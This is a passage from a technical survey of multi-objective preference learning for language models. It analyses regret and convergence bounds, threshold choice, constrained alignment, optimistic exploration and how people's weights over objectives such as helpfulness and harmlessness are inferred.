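$$D(\tilde\pi) - D(\pi^*) \;\le\; \frac{R}{\sqrt{T}} \;+\; 2\rho_n\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{m}\kappa_i^2}.$$

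The offline theorem in Xiong and Singh's February 2025 preprint assumes that the developer knows the weights $w_i$. Its bound has the same two parts, one falling as $1/\sqrt{T}$ and the other as $1/\sqrt{n}$, with a factor for coverage. The constants in the formula above come from the sketch, not from the theorem.

In this setting $T$ measures only computation, because every round reuses the same labels. If $R = 1$, the iteration error is at most 0.01 after 10,000 rounds and 0.001 after a million. If the estimation error is 0.1, the extra 990,000 rounds are hardly worth running, and only more or better-chosen comparisons would reduce that error. In the online version each round also collects new labels, so $T$ measures both computation and labeling.

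The coverage factor $\kappa_i$ can be large even when $n$ is large. Suppose the best policy always lists warning signs, the baseline never does, and they are otherwise alike. If a tenth of the harmlessness pairs differ in this feature and in nothing else, $\kappa_i$ is about $1/\sqrt{0.1} \approx 3.2$. If one pair in a hundred does, $\kappa_i$ is about 10. If none does, $\kappa_i$ is $\sqrt{n}$, and only the small constant $\lambda = 1/n$ keeps it finite. This $\sqrt{n}$ cancels the $1/\sqrt{n}$ in $\rho_n$, so adding more comparisons of the same kind never improves the bound.

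Since the factors enter as squares, the largest dominates. Suppose $\kappa_i$ is 1 for helpfulness and 10 for harmlessness, with 10,000 comparisons on each. Quadrupling the helpfulness comparisons lowers the estimation term by less than 1%, while quadrupling the harmlessness comparisons roughly halves it. A developer who already has far more helpfulness data would therefore gain almost nothing by collecting more of it.

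With a fixed weighted sum, an error on objective $i$ counts in proportion to its weight, so bad data on an objective with 5% of the weight does little harm. The projection algorithm is more sensitive to such errors because it puts its weight on whichever objective is furthest behind, which could be any of them.

Caution adds to this effect, since it makes a poorly covered objective look further behind than it is. Suppose C is the baseline, with a known score of 0.4 on both objectives, and the cautious estimates of harmlessness are 0.1 too low for both A and B. They then appear to have the vectors (0.9, 0) and (0.1, 0.8). The algorithm chooses a mixture that follows A about 44% of the time, which seems to have the vector (0.45, 0.45) but really has (0.45, 0.55). Uncertainty about harmlessness has lowered helpfulness by 0.05. If the underestimate were more than 0.2, no mixture of A and B would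 look as good as C, and the algorithm would stay with the baseline. That seems a reasonable response to bad safety data, but it means the trade-off a developer gets depends partly on which objective has the worse labels.

### Choosing the threshold

The target set depends on the threshold $c$, which Xiong and Singh say people can supply or developers can tune. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of the reward scale, so $c$ is meaningful only relative to the baseline's score $b$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an answer wins 60% of comparisons when its reward is about 0.41 higher. A developer who wants roughly a 60% chance of beating the baseline on each objective could use the minimum rule with $c = b + 0.41$, ignoring the KL penalty and the variation between answers.

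The ideal threshold $c^*$ is the highest that some policy can meet. At this threshold, the policy closest to the target set is also the best one under the aggregation rule. For the minimum rule with $m$ objectives, Xiong and Singh give a bound of $(\sqrt{m}+1)\,|c-c^*|$. With two objectives and a threshold error of 0.1, the worst objective may fall up to about 0.24 below the best attainable value.

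We can tighten this by treating the two kinds of error separately. If $c$ is too low, every policy in the target set has a minimum of at least $c$, so the loss is at most $c^* - c$. If $c$ is too high, the policy with the best minimum falls short of the target by at most $c - c^*$ on each objective, and its distance is at most $\sqrt{m}\,(c - c^*)$. The closest policy has at most this distance too, so its largest shortfall is no greater. Its minimum is therefore at least

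$$c - \sqrt{m}\,(c-c^*) \;=\; c^* - (\sqrt{m}-1)(c-c^*).$$

With two objectives and an error of 0.1, the loss is then at most 0.10 if the threshold is too low and 0.04 if it is too high.

In the example with A, B and C, the ideal threshold is 0.5. At 0.4, C already meets the target, so an algorithm that starts from C may stop there and lose the full 0.1. At 0.6, no policy meets the target, but the even mixture of A and B is still the closest, so nothing is lost. With two or three objectives, a threshold that is slightly too high is therefore safer than one that is too low. With more than four, the guarantee is better for a threshold that is too low. For nine objectives, as in the Med-PaLM 2 study, an error of 0.1 could lead to a loss of 0.2 if the threshold is too high.

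A developer can also search for the highest attainable threshold, raising it if the mixture's estimated distance tends to zero and lowering it if the distance levels off above zero. Starting from a range of length 1, seven such trials locate the threshold to within 0.01 without any new labels. The search can't be more accurate than the estimated rewards, though, and after $T$ rounds it can't reliably distinguish a distance of zero from one of order $R/\sqrt{T}$.

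### Turning some objectives into constraints

Many developers would rather not aggregate harmlessness with anything. They want the most helpful model that is harmless enough, as Dai and colleagues did in *Safe RLHF*. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization*, also treat alignment with conflicting objectives as a constrained problem. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, give a general form. If $\mathcal{S}$ contains the objectives to maximise and $\mathcal{H}$ the constrained ones, the problem is

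$$\max_\pi\; \sum_{k\in\mathcal{S}} w_k\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_k] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\pi[r_j] \ge c_j \;\text{ for every } j\in\mathcal{H}.$$

Here the developer chooses a harmlessness threshold instead of a target set. The constraint gives no credit for harmlessness above the threshold and sets no minimum for helpfulness. In the example, a threshold of 0.5 leads to the even mixture of A and B, but a threshold of 0.9 leads to B, which has a helpfulness of 0.1. No policy meets a threshold of 0.95, whereas an unreachable target set still has a closest policy. The constraint also applies to the reward alone, whereas in Xiong and Singh's method the KL penalty lowers every entry of the reward vectors, which makes the same threshold harder to meet.

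The usual method solves the problem as a sequence of weighted sums. Each constraint gets a Lagrange multiplier $\mu_j \ge 0$, and the policy maximises the weighted objectives plus $\mu_j r_j$ for each constrained objective. The algorithm raises $\mu_j$ when the policy violates the constraint and lowers it when the policy satisfies the constraint with slack. Both approaches therefore search for weights, one by measuring distance to a target set and the other by adjusting multipliers.

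Adjusting the weight on harmlessness can also make the policy alternate between extremes. With no KL penalty, A is the better policy when the weight is below 1, B is better when it is above 1, and they tie at exactly 1. An algorithm that adjusts the weight in small steps goes back and forth across 1, so its average policy can satisfy the constraint even when its current policy doesn't. Li and colleagues stress that this is a practical problem, because developers normally deploy the last model from training, not an average of all of them.

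One illustration is a game in which one player chooses $x$ to maximise $xy$ while the other chooses $y$ to minimise it. The solution is $x = y = 0$. When both players take simultaneous gradient steps of size $\alpha$, each step multiplies their distance from the solution by $\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}$, so they spiral outwards. With steps of 0.1, the distance grows about 145-fold in 1,000 steps. If instead $\alpha = 1/\sqrt{T}$, the distance grows by a factor of only about 1.65 over $T$ steps, and the players' average position approaches the solution at the rate $1/\sqrt{T}$, even though their final position is farther from it than their starting point.

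Li and colleagues stop the spiral by updating the policy and the prices in response to predictions of each other. In each round, the algorithm first predicts the next policy from the last predicted prices, and the next prices from the last predicted policy. It then updates both using these predictions, with a penalty on large changes. In the game with $xy$, the same method with steps of 0.1 shrinks the distance to less than 1% of its starting value in 1,000 steps. The technique is called optimism, which here means predicting the next gradient, not exploring by acting on favourable reward estimates.

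The last policy provably converges to the best one if the algorithm can choose any probabilities for the answers. A neural network can't represent every set of probabilities, so its last policy provably converges only to a neighbourhood of the best one. The size of that neighbourhood depends on the estimation error and on how much the network restricts the choice of policy.

The theorem assumes that rewards are bounded, that some policy satisfies every constraint by some margin, and that the reference policy gives every possible answer at least some fixed probability $p_{\min} > 0$. Language models technically satisfy the last assumption, but with 50,000 tokens to choose from there are about $10^{470}$ answers of 100 tokens, so $p_{\min}$ is at most about $10^{-470}$. Convergence in the limit still holds with such a small value, but a convergence rate that depended on it would be useless.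 The guarantee also applies only to the learned rewards, so a policy can meet the constraint according to a reward model that overrates harmlessness and still violate it in reality.

Other methods also avoid returning a mixture. Li and colleagues describe "one-shot" methods, which substitute the closed-form best policy into the problem and then solve only for the dual variables. This works well if the developer can produce that policy, but a trained network may not match it. *MPO* (2025) computes weights for existing single-objective policies and combines them into one weighted product, without further reinforcement learning. *Preference Optimization on Pareto Sets* (Roy et al., 2025) searches over weights to find the Pareto optimal point that a separate preference function ranks highest. The method's last iterate approaches a stationary point (where small changes bring no improvement) at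 the rate $1/\sqrt{K}$ after $K$ steps. It requires smooth, strongly convex objectives, which rules out most neural networks.

These methods all rely on the KL penalty to give each weighted-sum problem a single best policy instead of a tie. But when $\beta$ is small, that policy is very sensitive to the weights. If the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often, equal weights produce each half the time. At $\beta = 0.01$, raising the weight on helpfulness from 0.50 to 0.51 makes the policy give A 83% of the time, and at 0.55 it almost never gives B. A small error in the final weights can therefore undo the balance the algorithm was meant to find.

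A single policy doesn't guarantee balanced answers either. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A, B and C equally often, $\beta = 0.1$, and expected harmlessness must be at least 0.5. Among the policies that meet this constraint, the one with the highest expected helpfulness after the penalty gives A about 46% of the time, B 48% and C 6%. Nearly half of its answers have a harmlessness of 0.1, even though it satisfies the constraint.

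## Deciding which comparisons to collect

An online learner can generate answers that its data cover poorly and collect human comparisons of them, so it needs a rule for choosing which answers to try. A learner limited to stored comparisons can only be cautious about such answers.

The simplest rule is the greedy one, in which the learner fits the rewards, trains the best policy for them and collects comparisons on that policy's outputs. One unlucky label can make this rule fail. Suppose the reference policy gives two answers equally often, rewards lie between 0 and $B = 5$, and the better answer's reward is 1 higher. The worse answer wins their first comparison 27% of the time. When it does, maximum likelihood estimates its reward as 5 higher than the better answer's, the largest gap allowed. At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy then gives the better answer about once in $e^{50}$ tries (roughly $5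 \times 10^{21}$), so in practice the learner never collects the label that would correct the mistake.

### Optimism when only comparisons are visible

The classic remedy is optimism, which means acting on the most favourable reward estimate that the data allow. The learner then tries untested answers that might be good, and the resulting labels either confirm their estimates or lower them. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) traces the principle to Lai and Robbins's 1985 work on bandits.

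Comparisons add a complication. They leave the zero point open, so a learner could become ever more optimistic without favouring any answer over another. It has to be optimistic about an answer's advantage over a fixed baseline policy instead. Value-incentivized preference optimization, which Cen and colleagues proposed in 2024, does this by adding the best attainable value to the log-likelihood. With a baseline whose expected reward is fixed at $b$, each round solves

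$$\max_{\theta}\Big\{\max_{\pi} V_\theta(\pi) \;-\; \eta\,\mathcal{L}(\theta)\Big\}, \qquad \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}[r_\theta] = b.$$

Here $V_\theta$ is the regularised value under the estimated reward $r_\theta$, $\mathcal{L}$ is the negative log-likelihood of all labels so far, and $\eta$ sets the weight on fitting the data relative to optimism.

The inner maximum has a simple form. The best policy $\pi_\theta$ for $r_\theta$ satisfies $r_\theta(x,y) - \beta\log\big(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big) = \beta \log Z(x)$ for every answer $y$, and the right side, averaged over prompts, is the best attainable value. Averaging the left side over the baseline's answers gives

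$$\max_\pi V_\theta(\pi) \;=\; b - \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\,y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

So being optimistic amounts to making the baseline's answers less likely. Xiong and Singh use this identity to run the method without an explicit reward model.

The optimism fades as comparisons accumulate. For example, suppose the baseline always gives an old answer, the reference policy gives an old and a new answer equally often, and $\beta = 1$. If the new answer has won $W$ of $n$ comparisons with the old one, maximum likelihood estimates its chance of winning as $W/n$. Setting the derivative of the optimistic objective to zero instead gives $\eta W/(\eta n - 1)$, and if that isn't a probability within the reward limit, the estimate is at the limit. With $\eta = 1$, two wins out of four give an estimate of 67%, and 50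 wins out of 100 give 50.5%.

For $m$ objectives, Xiong and Singh replace the single reward with the weighted sum that the projection step has chosen for the round, and add up the log-likelihoods:

$$\max_{\theta_1,\dots,\theta_m}\left\{\max_\pi\left(\sum_{i=1}^m \omega_{t,i}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[r_{\theta_i}] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\right) - \eta\sum_{i=1}^m \mathcal{L}_i(\theta_i)\right\}.$$

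The policy that attains the inner maximum generates two answers, and people compare them. Xiong and Singh handle stored data by changing the sign of the inner maximum, which makes the method cautious instead of optimistic.

The exploration bonus for objective $i$ is proportional to its current weight $\omega_{t,i}$. Under the minimum rule, the learner therefore adds a bonus only for the objectives that are behind and uses the plain maximum-likelihood estimate for the others.

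Optimism can be risky when the objective is harmlessness. Xiong and Singh's theorem sets $\eta = 1/\sqrt{T}$, which is 0.01 for 10,000 rounds. In the two-answer case, the new answer has to lose about 100 comparisons before its estimated reward falls below the upper limit. Until then, the learner treats it as close to the most harmless answer possible. That may be acceptable if only paid labellers see the answers, but it is hard to defend if patients do.

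### The online theorem for several objectives

Xiong and Singh prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and up to logarithms in $T$,

$$D(\tilde\pi) - D(\pi^*) \;\le\; \frac{K}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $\tilde\pi$ draws one of the $T$ policies at random. The factor $K$ is polynomial in $m$, $d$, $e^{B}$, $e^{1/\beta}$ and $\kappa$, the largest ratio of the baseline's probabilities to the reference policy's. It also contains terms for learning people's weights, which the algorithm does at the same time.

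The exponential terms are worse than the theorem suggests. The proof needs a limit on how much any two policies in the run can differ, because the learner can correct an error only on answers that its policies generate. The supporting lemma states that no answer is more than $e^{4/\beta}$ times as likely under one policy as under another, but its proof gives $e^{4B/\beta}$. Two later lines also omit a factor of $1/T$, which leaves a term of order $Bd$ that does not vanish as $T$ grows, but restoring the factor gives the stated rate.

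Even with known weights, the corrected proof leaves a term of order $e^{B+4B/\beta}/\sqrt{T}$, multiplied by a polynomial in $m$, $d$ and $\kappa$. If we ignore the polynomial and set $B = 1$, this term falls below 1 after about 22,000 rounds when $\beta = 1$, and after about $4 \times 10^{35}$ rounds when $\beta = 0.1$.

The bound covers the final mixture, not the sum of the per-round distances, so Xiong and Singh's term "sublinear regret" is accurate only for pooled totals. Their proof averages the reward vectors of all rounds, each minus its KL penalty, and bounds the distance from this average to the target set. The excess distance multiplied by $T$ grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. When the rule is a weighted sum with a threshold above any attainable value, pooling makes no difference and the proof also bounds the ordinary cumulative regret.

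The theorem also has to deal with objectives that people seldom mention. In the online setting, a person who sees two answers reports one objective, and the learner receives a label on that objective only. Xiong and Singh assume that the chance of reporting an objective grows exponentially with its weight times the difference in reward. That product lies between 0 and $B$, so the chance is at least

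$$\frac{1}{1+(m-1)e^{B}} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{m e^{B}}.$$

Every objective therefore keeps receiving labels, even one with zero weight. With nine objectives, the guaranteed share is 4% of rounds at $B = 1$ but only about one round in 1,300 at $B = 5$. This introduces an extra factor of $me^{B}$ in the proof, separate from the one caused by near-certain labels.

The guaranteed share depends entirely on the assumed formula. Someone who doesn't know that two drugs interact will never report the interaction, however many pairs they read. Asking about every objective by name avoids this problem and removes the factor $me^{B}$ from this step, but it requires $m$ labels per round.

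### Linear regret for an exponentially long time

Both value-incentivized preference optimization and its multi-objective version draw the two answers in each pair from the current policy. Li and Yan show that this can waste nearly all the labels. The methods optimistically favor answers when it is uncertain how they compare with the baseline, but then compare those answers with each other instead of with the baseline.

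Their example has three answers. The best has a reward of 1 and the other two have 0. The reference policy gives each a third of the time, and the baseline gives the best one more than half the time. With probability $4/9$, the first pair omits the best answer, so the label doesn't show how the best answer compares with the others. The optimistic estimate then assigns a reward of 0 to the best answer and $B$ to at least one of the others. The next policy gives the best answer with probability below $e^{-B/\beta}$, so the next pair almost certainly omits it too.

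Li and Yan prove that if $B/\beta \ge 3$, then with probability at least 16%, every policy after the first is at least 0.5 below the best, up to round $e^{B/\beta}/2$. Changing the balance between optimism and fit does not prevent this. They note that InstructGPT worked best with $\beta$ around 0.01 to 0.02. At $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.02$, $e^{B/\beta}/2$ is about $2.6 \times 10^{21}$ rounds.

This is compatible with the upper bound of order $e^{2B+B/\beta}\sqrt{\kappa dT}$ for the same method, which is uninformative until $T$ is exponentially large. With $B = 1$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $\kappa = d = 1$, the upper bound falls below 0.5 per round only after about 100 billion rounds. The linear regret in the example lasts for the first 11,000 rounds, and neither result covers the rounds in between.

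The lower-bound example also applies to Xiong and Singh's algorithm when $m = 1$ and the baseline always gives the best answer, although neither paper makes this comparison. With $m = 1$, the weight is always 1 and the projection step has no effect, so the algorithm maximises the same kind of objective and uses the same sampling rule.

Two of Xiong and Singh's conditions restrain the optimism. One fixes the baseline's reward at its true value, here 1, and the other limits the coefficient vector to length $B$. With one feature per answer and $B = 5$, the optimistic estimate still gives at least one of the worse answers a reward of $\sqrt{12} \approx 3.5$ or more, about 2.5 above the best answer. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy gives the best answer with probability below $e^{-24}$. With constant probability, no pair then includes the best answer for about 25 billion rounds. Mixing the policies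 doesn't help, since they all almost never give that answer. The mixture's gap to the best attainable value stays above 0.5 throughout those rounds.

The same failure can occur with several objectives, for instance when they are all copies of this one. Different objectives may then have optimistic estimates for different answers, which shortens the bad period but leaves its length exponential in $1/\beta$.

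### Comparing each policy with the one before it

Li and Yan show that drawing one answer from the current policy and the other from the baseline, so that each label concerns the difference the learner is unsure about, fails when the baseline is poor. Suppose the rewards are 0, $B$ and $B-2$, and the reference policy, which is also the baseline, gives each of the two good answers with small probability $q$. Both good answers beat the bad one almost every time, so the labels cannot show which is better. For $\beta \le 1$ and $1/q \le e^{B/\beta}$, with probability at least $1/64$, the learner has a gap of at least 0.01 in every round after the first until round $\min(1/q,\, e^{B}/2)$. With $B = 10$ and $q = 0.0001$, that is 10,000 rounds. The guaranteed gap is small, but collecting a hundred times as many comparisons with the bad answer would do little to reduce it.

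Their own method moves the baseline along with the learner and compares answers from $\pi_t$ with answers from $\pi_{t-1}$. As the policies improve, so does the opponent, and close contests between good answers replace foregone conclusions. For a bandit with $a$ alternatives and no prompts, the regret is at most of order

$$\big(\tau + \kappa_0^{\beta}\, T^{(\beta+1)/(\beta+2)}\big)\,\mathrm{poly}(a, B, \log T).$$

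The constants $\tau$ and $\kappa_0$ describe how well the reference policy agrees with people. Whenever the odds that people prefer one answer to another are at least $\tau$, the reference policy must give the preferred answer at least $1/\kappa_0$ times the probability of the other. A poor reference policy does limited damage because $\kappa_0$ is raised to the power $\beta$. If $\kappa_0 = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.1$, then $\kappa_0^\beta$ is only about 2.5.

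Ignoring polynomial factors, the older bound is of order $e^{2B+B/\beta}\sqrt{T}$. At $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, it becomes smaller than the new method's bound only after $10^{218}$ rounds. At $\beta = 1$, the new method's rate is $T^{2/3}$, and the older bound becomes smaller after about 66 million rounds. Li and Yan conjecture that removing the exponential factor requires a slower rate, and they leave open whether their rate is the best possible.

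The bound grows with $a$, so it suits the same problems as a Blackwell winner, such as choosing among a few finished models. The sampling rule may still be useful for training a language model. Successive policies in the projection algorithm often favour different objectives, so a pair of answers drawn from two of them would tend to show a real trade-off, whereas two answers from one policy may both be cautious. Neither paper analyses the sampling rule combined with the projection algorithm.

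### Learning without deliberate exploration

The $\sqrt{T}$ rate comes from research before 2025 on duelling bandits and on comparisons of trajectories. Several newer results show that a KL penalty allows much faster rates, even for a greedy learner. Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, reports that Wu and colleagues proved logarithmic regret for greedy online learning in 2025, and adds a bound that does not grow with $T$ at all. Lee, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences*, allow preferences that run in a cycle. The three results measure different things:

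| Greedy result | What counts as regret | Growth with $T$ | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues, as Kang reports it | Gap in regularised value of the policy in use | $\log T$ | KL penalty, limited reward class |
| Kang | Gap in reward of the single answer the fitted reward ranks highest | Bounded | KL penalty, compact reward class containing the truth, clear best answer under every reward in the class |
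| Lee and colleagues | Half minus the policy's regularised chance of beating its strongest opponent | $(\log T)^2$ | Any strongly convex penalty, features that span all directions |

The penalty helps because the regularised value is flat near its maximum. For a policy $\pi_{\hat r}$ trained on an estimated reward, the gap is exactly

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_{\hat r}) \;=\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\hat r}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big],$$

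which shrinks with the square of the error in the reward. Take two answers that the reference policy gives equally often, with a true reward difference of 1 and $\beta = 1$. Overestimating the difference by 0.1 costs 0.00095, and overestimating it by 0.2 costs 0.0037, about four times as much. If the error after $t$ rounds is $1/\sqrt{t}$, losses proportional to the error add up to about 199 over 10,000 rounds. Losses proportional to its square add up to fewer than 10.

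Lee and colleagues prove the same quadratic relation without the closed-form policy that the KL penalty provides. In their model, the chance that one answer beats another depends on a matrix that combines the two answers' features, so preferences need not come from a reward. The relation also improves the regret bound for explore-then-commit, which was $T^{2/3}$ for winners without a reward model because the gap fell as $1/\sqrt{N}$ after $N$ exploratory rounds. If the gap falls as $1/N$, balancing $N$ against $T/N$ gives $\sqrt{T}$, the rate Lee and colleagues prove for their version of the method.

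Their logarithmic regret bound is smaller than their $\sqrt{T}$ bound only after many rounds. The logarithmic bound is of order $d^4(\log T)^2/(\beta C_{\min})$ and the other is of order $d^2\sqrt{T/C_{\min}}$, where $C_{\min}$ measures how well the available answers span the features. With $d = 10$, $\beta = 0.1$ and $C_{\min} = 1$, the logarithmic bound is smaller only after about 500 billion rounds, ignoring constant factors.

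Kang's bounded regret result relies on a gap in the possible losses. Under the stated conditions, choosing the best answer according to any reward in the class loses either nothing or at least a fixed amount. Any reward that causes a loss also fits the population of labels worse by a fixed margin, so the chance of fitting one falls fast enough for the expected losses to have a finite sum. For stored comparisons of the reference policy's answers, Kang proves that the expected loss falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. These bounds do not cover the answers that the learner samples along the way, so they suit a reward model that will later choose the best of several drafts and are less informative about what users experience during training.

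The constant that bounds the regret can also be very large. The two-answer example from the start of this section satisfies Kang's conditions if the reward class contains every difference of at least some minimum size and at most $B$. The first pair contains both answers half the time, and the worse one then wins with probability 27%. If it wins, the learner ranks the wrong answer first until another pair contains both answers, which takes about $e^{B/\beta}/2$ rounds. The expected regret is therefore at least about $e^{B/\beta}/15$, which is about 1,500 at $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, and $3 \times 10^{20}$ at $B = 5$. This derivation is not in Kang's paper. The policy's regularised value is also about 1 below the best in each of those rounds, so a logarithmic bound for the same learner must contain a constant of at least this order. Greedy learning depends on the KL penalty to keep every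 answer possible, but when $\beta$ is small, the policy may produce one of the answers only once in $10^{21}$ samples.

All three greedy results concern a single preference. Extending them to several objectives looks plausible when the weights are fixed, because the gap is still quadratic in the error of the weighted reward. The argument fails if the objectives are combined with a rule such as the minimum.

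Policies A, B and C again have vectors (0.9, 0.1), (0.1, 0.9) and (0.4, 0.4), and C is the baseline. If the learner overestimates the harmlessness of A and B by 0.1, it follows A about 56% of the time instead of 50%, and the true minimum falls from 0.5 to 0.45. An error of 0.2 lowers it to 0.4. The loss is proportional to the error, even with a KL penalty, because errors in the estimates directly shift how the learner balances the objectives. Errors of order $1/\sqrt{t}$ then add up to regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Kang's condition also fails here. It requires a clear best answer, which rules out ties, and the even mixture is best only because A and B tie under equal weights.

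## Learning how people weigh the objectives

Per-objective comparisons show how policies differ on each objective, but not how much each objective matters. Suppose a learner knows that policies A and B have reward vectors (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) for helpfulness and harmlessness. A is better for someone who puts more than half the weight on helpfulness, and B is better for someone who puts less. More labels on either objective won't show which policy a person prefers. People can state their weights. Otherwise, the learner has to infer them from the objectives people choose to comment on or from their overall comparisons.

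### Weights announced in each round

Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, study a learner that receives new weights before every episode, like a self-driving car whose next passenger may want a smooth ride or a fast one. An adversary may choose the weights, so the guarantee has to hold for every sequence of them. Regret compares the learner with whichever policy is best for the current weights $w_t$:

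$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[\max_\pi \sum_{i=1}^m w_{t,i}S_i(\pi) - \sum_{i=1}^m w_{t,i}S_i(\pi_t)\Big].$$

Algorithms designed to match the best fixed policy can have linear regret against this benchmark. If the weights alternate between helpfulness alone and harmlessness alone, a learner that switches between A and B to match them scores 0.9 in every round. A learner that always uses A, B or a fixed mixture of the two averages 0.5, so its regret grows by 0.4 per round.

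Wu and colleagues' learner knows every reward function in advance but has to discover how actions change the state. With $s$ states, $a$ actions, $H$ steps per episode and rewards between 0 and 1, its regret is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\min\{m,s\}\,H^2\,s\,a\,T},$$

ignoring logarithms, once $T$ is large enough. They also prove that no algorithm can improve on this order for every problem and every sequence of weights.

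The factor $\min\{m,s\}$ appears because the learner must be ready for any weights. To choose an action, the learner estimates the average future reward that follows it. For one fixed set of weights, $n$ observations of an action give an error of order $H/\sqrt n$. To cover all weights, we can place a fine grid over them and require the estimate to be accurate at every grid point. The number of points grows exponentially with $m$, and the squared error grows with the logarithm of that number, so the squared error is $m$ times as large. A grid over the possible future rewards of the $s$ states gives a factor of $s$ instead, and the smaller factor applies. With nine objectives, regret is about three times as large as with fixed weights if there are 1,000 states, and about twice as large if there are four.

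The same idea works before anyone announces the weights. Wu and colleagues show that on the order of $\min\{m,s\}H^3sa/\varepsilon^2$ exploratory episodes are enough to find, for any weights chosen later, a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best.

Regret should be lower than this worst case when the objectives agree. Zhang, Xiong and Zhang (2026), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Using Routed Ensembles and Trajectory Attribution*, measure how much the objectives conflict. They assume that mixtures of $k$ basis policies can reproduce the best policy for any weights. Their conflict coefficient $\Gamma$ is the largest $\chi^2$ divergence between any basis policy and the equal mixture of all $k$. It ranges from 0, when the basis policies are identical, to at most $k-1$. For two basis policies that never give the same answer, $\Gamma = 1$. If there are two possible answers and each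 policy gives a different one 75% of the time, $\Gamma = 0.25$.

Their upper bound on regret is of order $H\sqrt{C(1+\Gamma)T}$, ignoring logarithms, where $C$ measures how hard it is to explore all policies at once. They also state a lower bound of order $H\sqrt{(1+\Gamma)T}$. Nine basis policies with nothing in common therefore triple the regret if $C$ stays the same, while nine objectives that all favour one policy do not increase it. But the upper bound assumes that the learner keeps giving every basis policy a share of the rounds. An adversary could violate this assumption by announcing the same weights for 5,000 rounds and then switching, whereas Wu and colleagues' bound would still apply.

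Both results require numerical rewards. In the one-step setting with known rewards and announced weights, the learner would have nothing left to learn. A chatbot developer, however, doesn't know the rewards and has no state changes to discover. If every fitted reward is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, every weighted sum of the fitted rewards is also within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, and the policy trained on them is within $2\varepsilon$ of the best for any weights. Announced weights therefore add little difficulty, as long as the labels cover the answers each set of weights would favour.

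People find it hard to give meaningful numerical weights. The scale of a fitted reward depends on how consistently people label that objective, so a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness can represent a different trade-off after the labelling guidelines improve. Someone who has never seen the reward scale has no good way to choose between 0.6 and 0.7.

### Weights from what people choose to report

Xiong and Singh avoid asking for numbers. In their online setting, people report only the objective on which two answers seem to differ most, so the reports carry information about the weights. If $\Delta_i$ is the difference in reward on objective $i$, the assumed chance of naming that objective is

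$$P(i) = \frac{e^{w_i|\Delta_i|}}{\sum_{k=1}^{m}e^{w_k|\Delta_k|}}.$$

Suppose someone gives helpfulness a weight of 0.7 and harmlessness a weight of 0.3, and the answers differ by 1 on helpfulness and 2 on harmlessness. The exponents are 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 and 0.3 × 2 = 0.6, so the person names helpfulness with probability $1/(1+e^{-0.1})$, or 52.5%. The probability is close to 50% because the larger difference on harmlessness almost makes up for its smaller weight.

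The learner runs this calculation in reverse, choosing the weights that best explain the reports given its current reward estimates. With the same differences, a share $p$ of reports naming helpfulness implies a weight of

$$w = \frac{2+\log\big(p/(1-p)\big)}{3}.$$

A share of 57.5% instead of 52.5% would raise the estimated weight from 0.70 to 0.77. About 180 reports on such pairs reduce the standard error of the weight to 0.05. If the differences were only 0.1 and 0.2, the expected share would be 50.25%, and the same precision would take about 18,000 reports. When two answers are almost the same on every objective, people report a preference almost at random, whatever their weights.

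Xiong and Singh therefore assume that there is a constant $\gamma > 0$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho,\;y_1\sim\pi^*,\;y_2\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big|r_i(x,y_1)-r_i(x,y_2)\big| \ge \gamma \qquad\text{for every } i.$$

On every objective, the average absolute difference in reward between an answer from the best policy and one from the reference policy must be at least $\gamma$. The stated justification is that fine-tuning should improve the expected reward. The assumption is weaker than that, because two policies with the same expected reward can still satisfy it if the rewards of their answers vary enough.

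The bound on the error in the weights after $t$ rounds is of order $1/(\gamma\sqrt t)$, multiplied by a polynomial in $m$, $d$, $e^B$ and $e^{1/\beta}$. The factor $1/\gamma$ arises because the reports limit only the product of the weight error and the reward difference, so the proof divides by the smallest average difference, $\gamma$, to limit the weight error alone. Halving $\gamma$ doubles the bound, so the learner needs four times as many rounds for the same guarantee. The proof must also convert accuracy on the pairs people saw into accuracy on pairs from the best and reference policies. When $B = 1$, this adds a factor of $e^{8/\beta}$, which is about $5.5\times10^{34}$ at $\beta = 0.1$.

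A single uninformative objective makes the bound infinite. For example, if one objective is to answer in English and every answer does, people's comparisons can't show how much they care about it, so $\gamma$ is zero. With a weighted sum, not knowing this weight does little harm, because the objective adds the same amount to every answer. But any weight the learner gives it leaves less for the other objectives, which makes the KL penalty relatively stronger.

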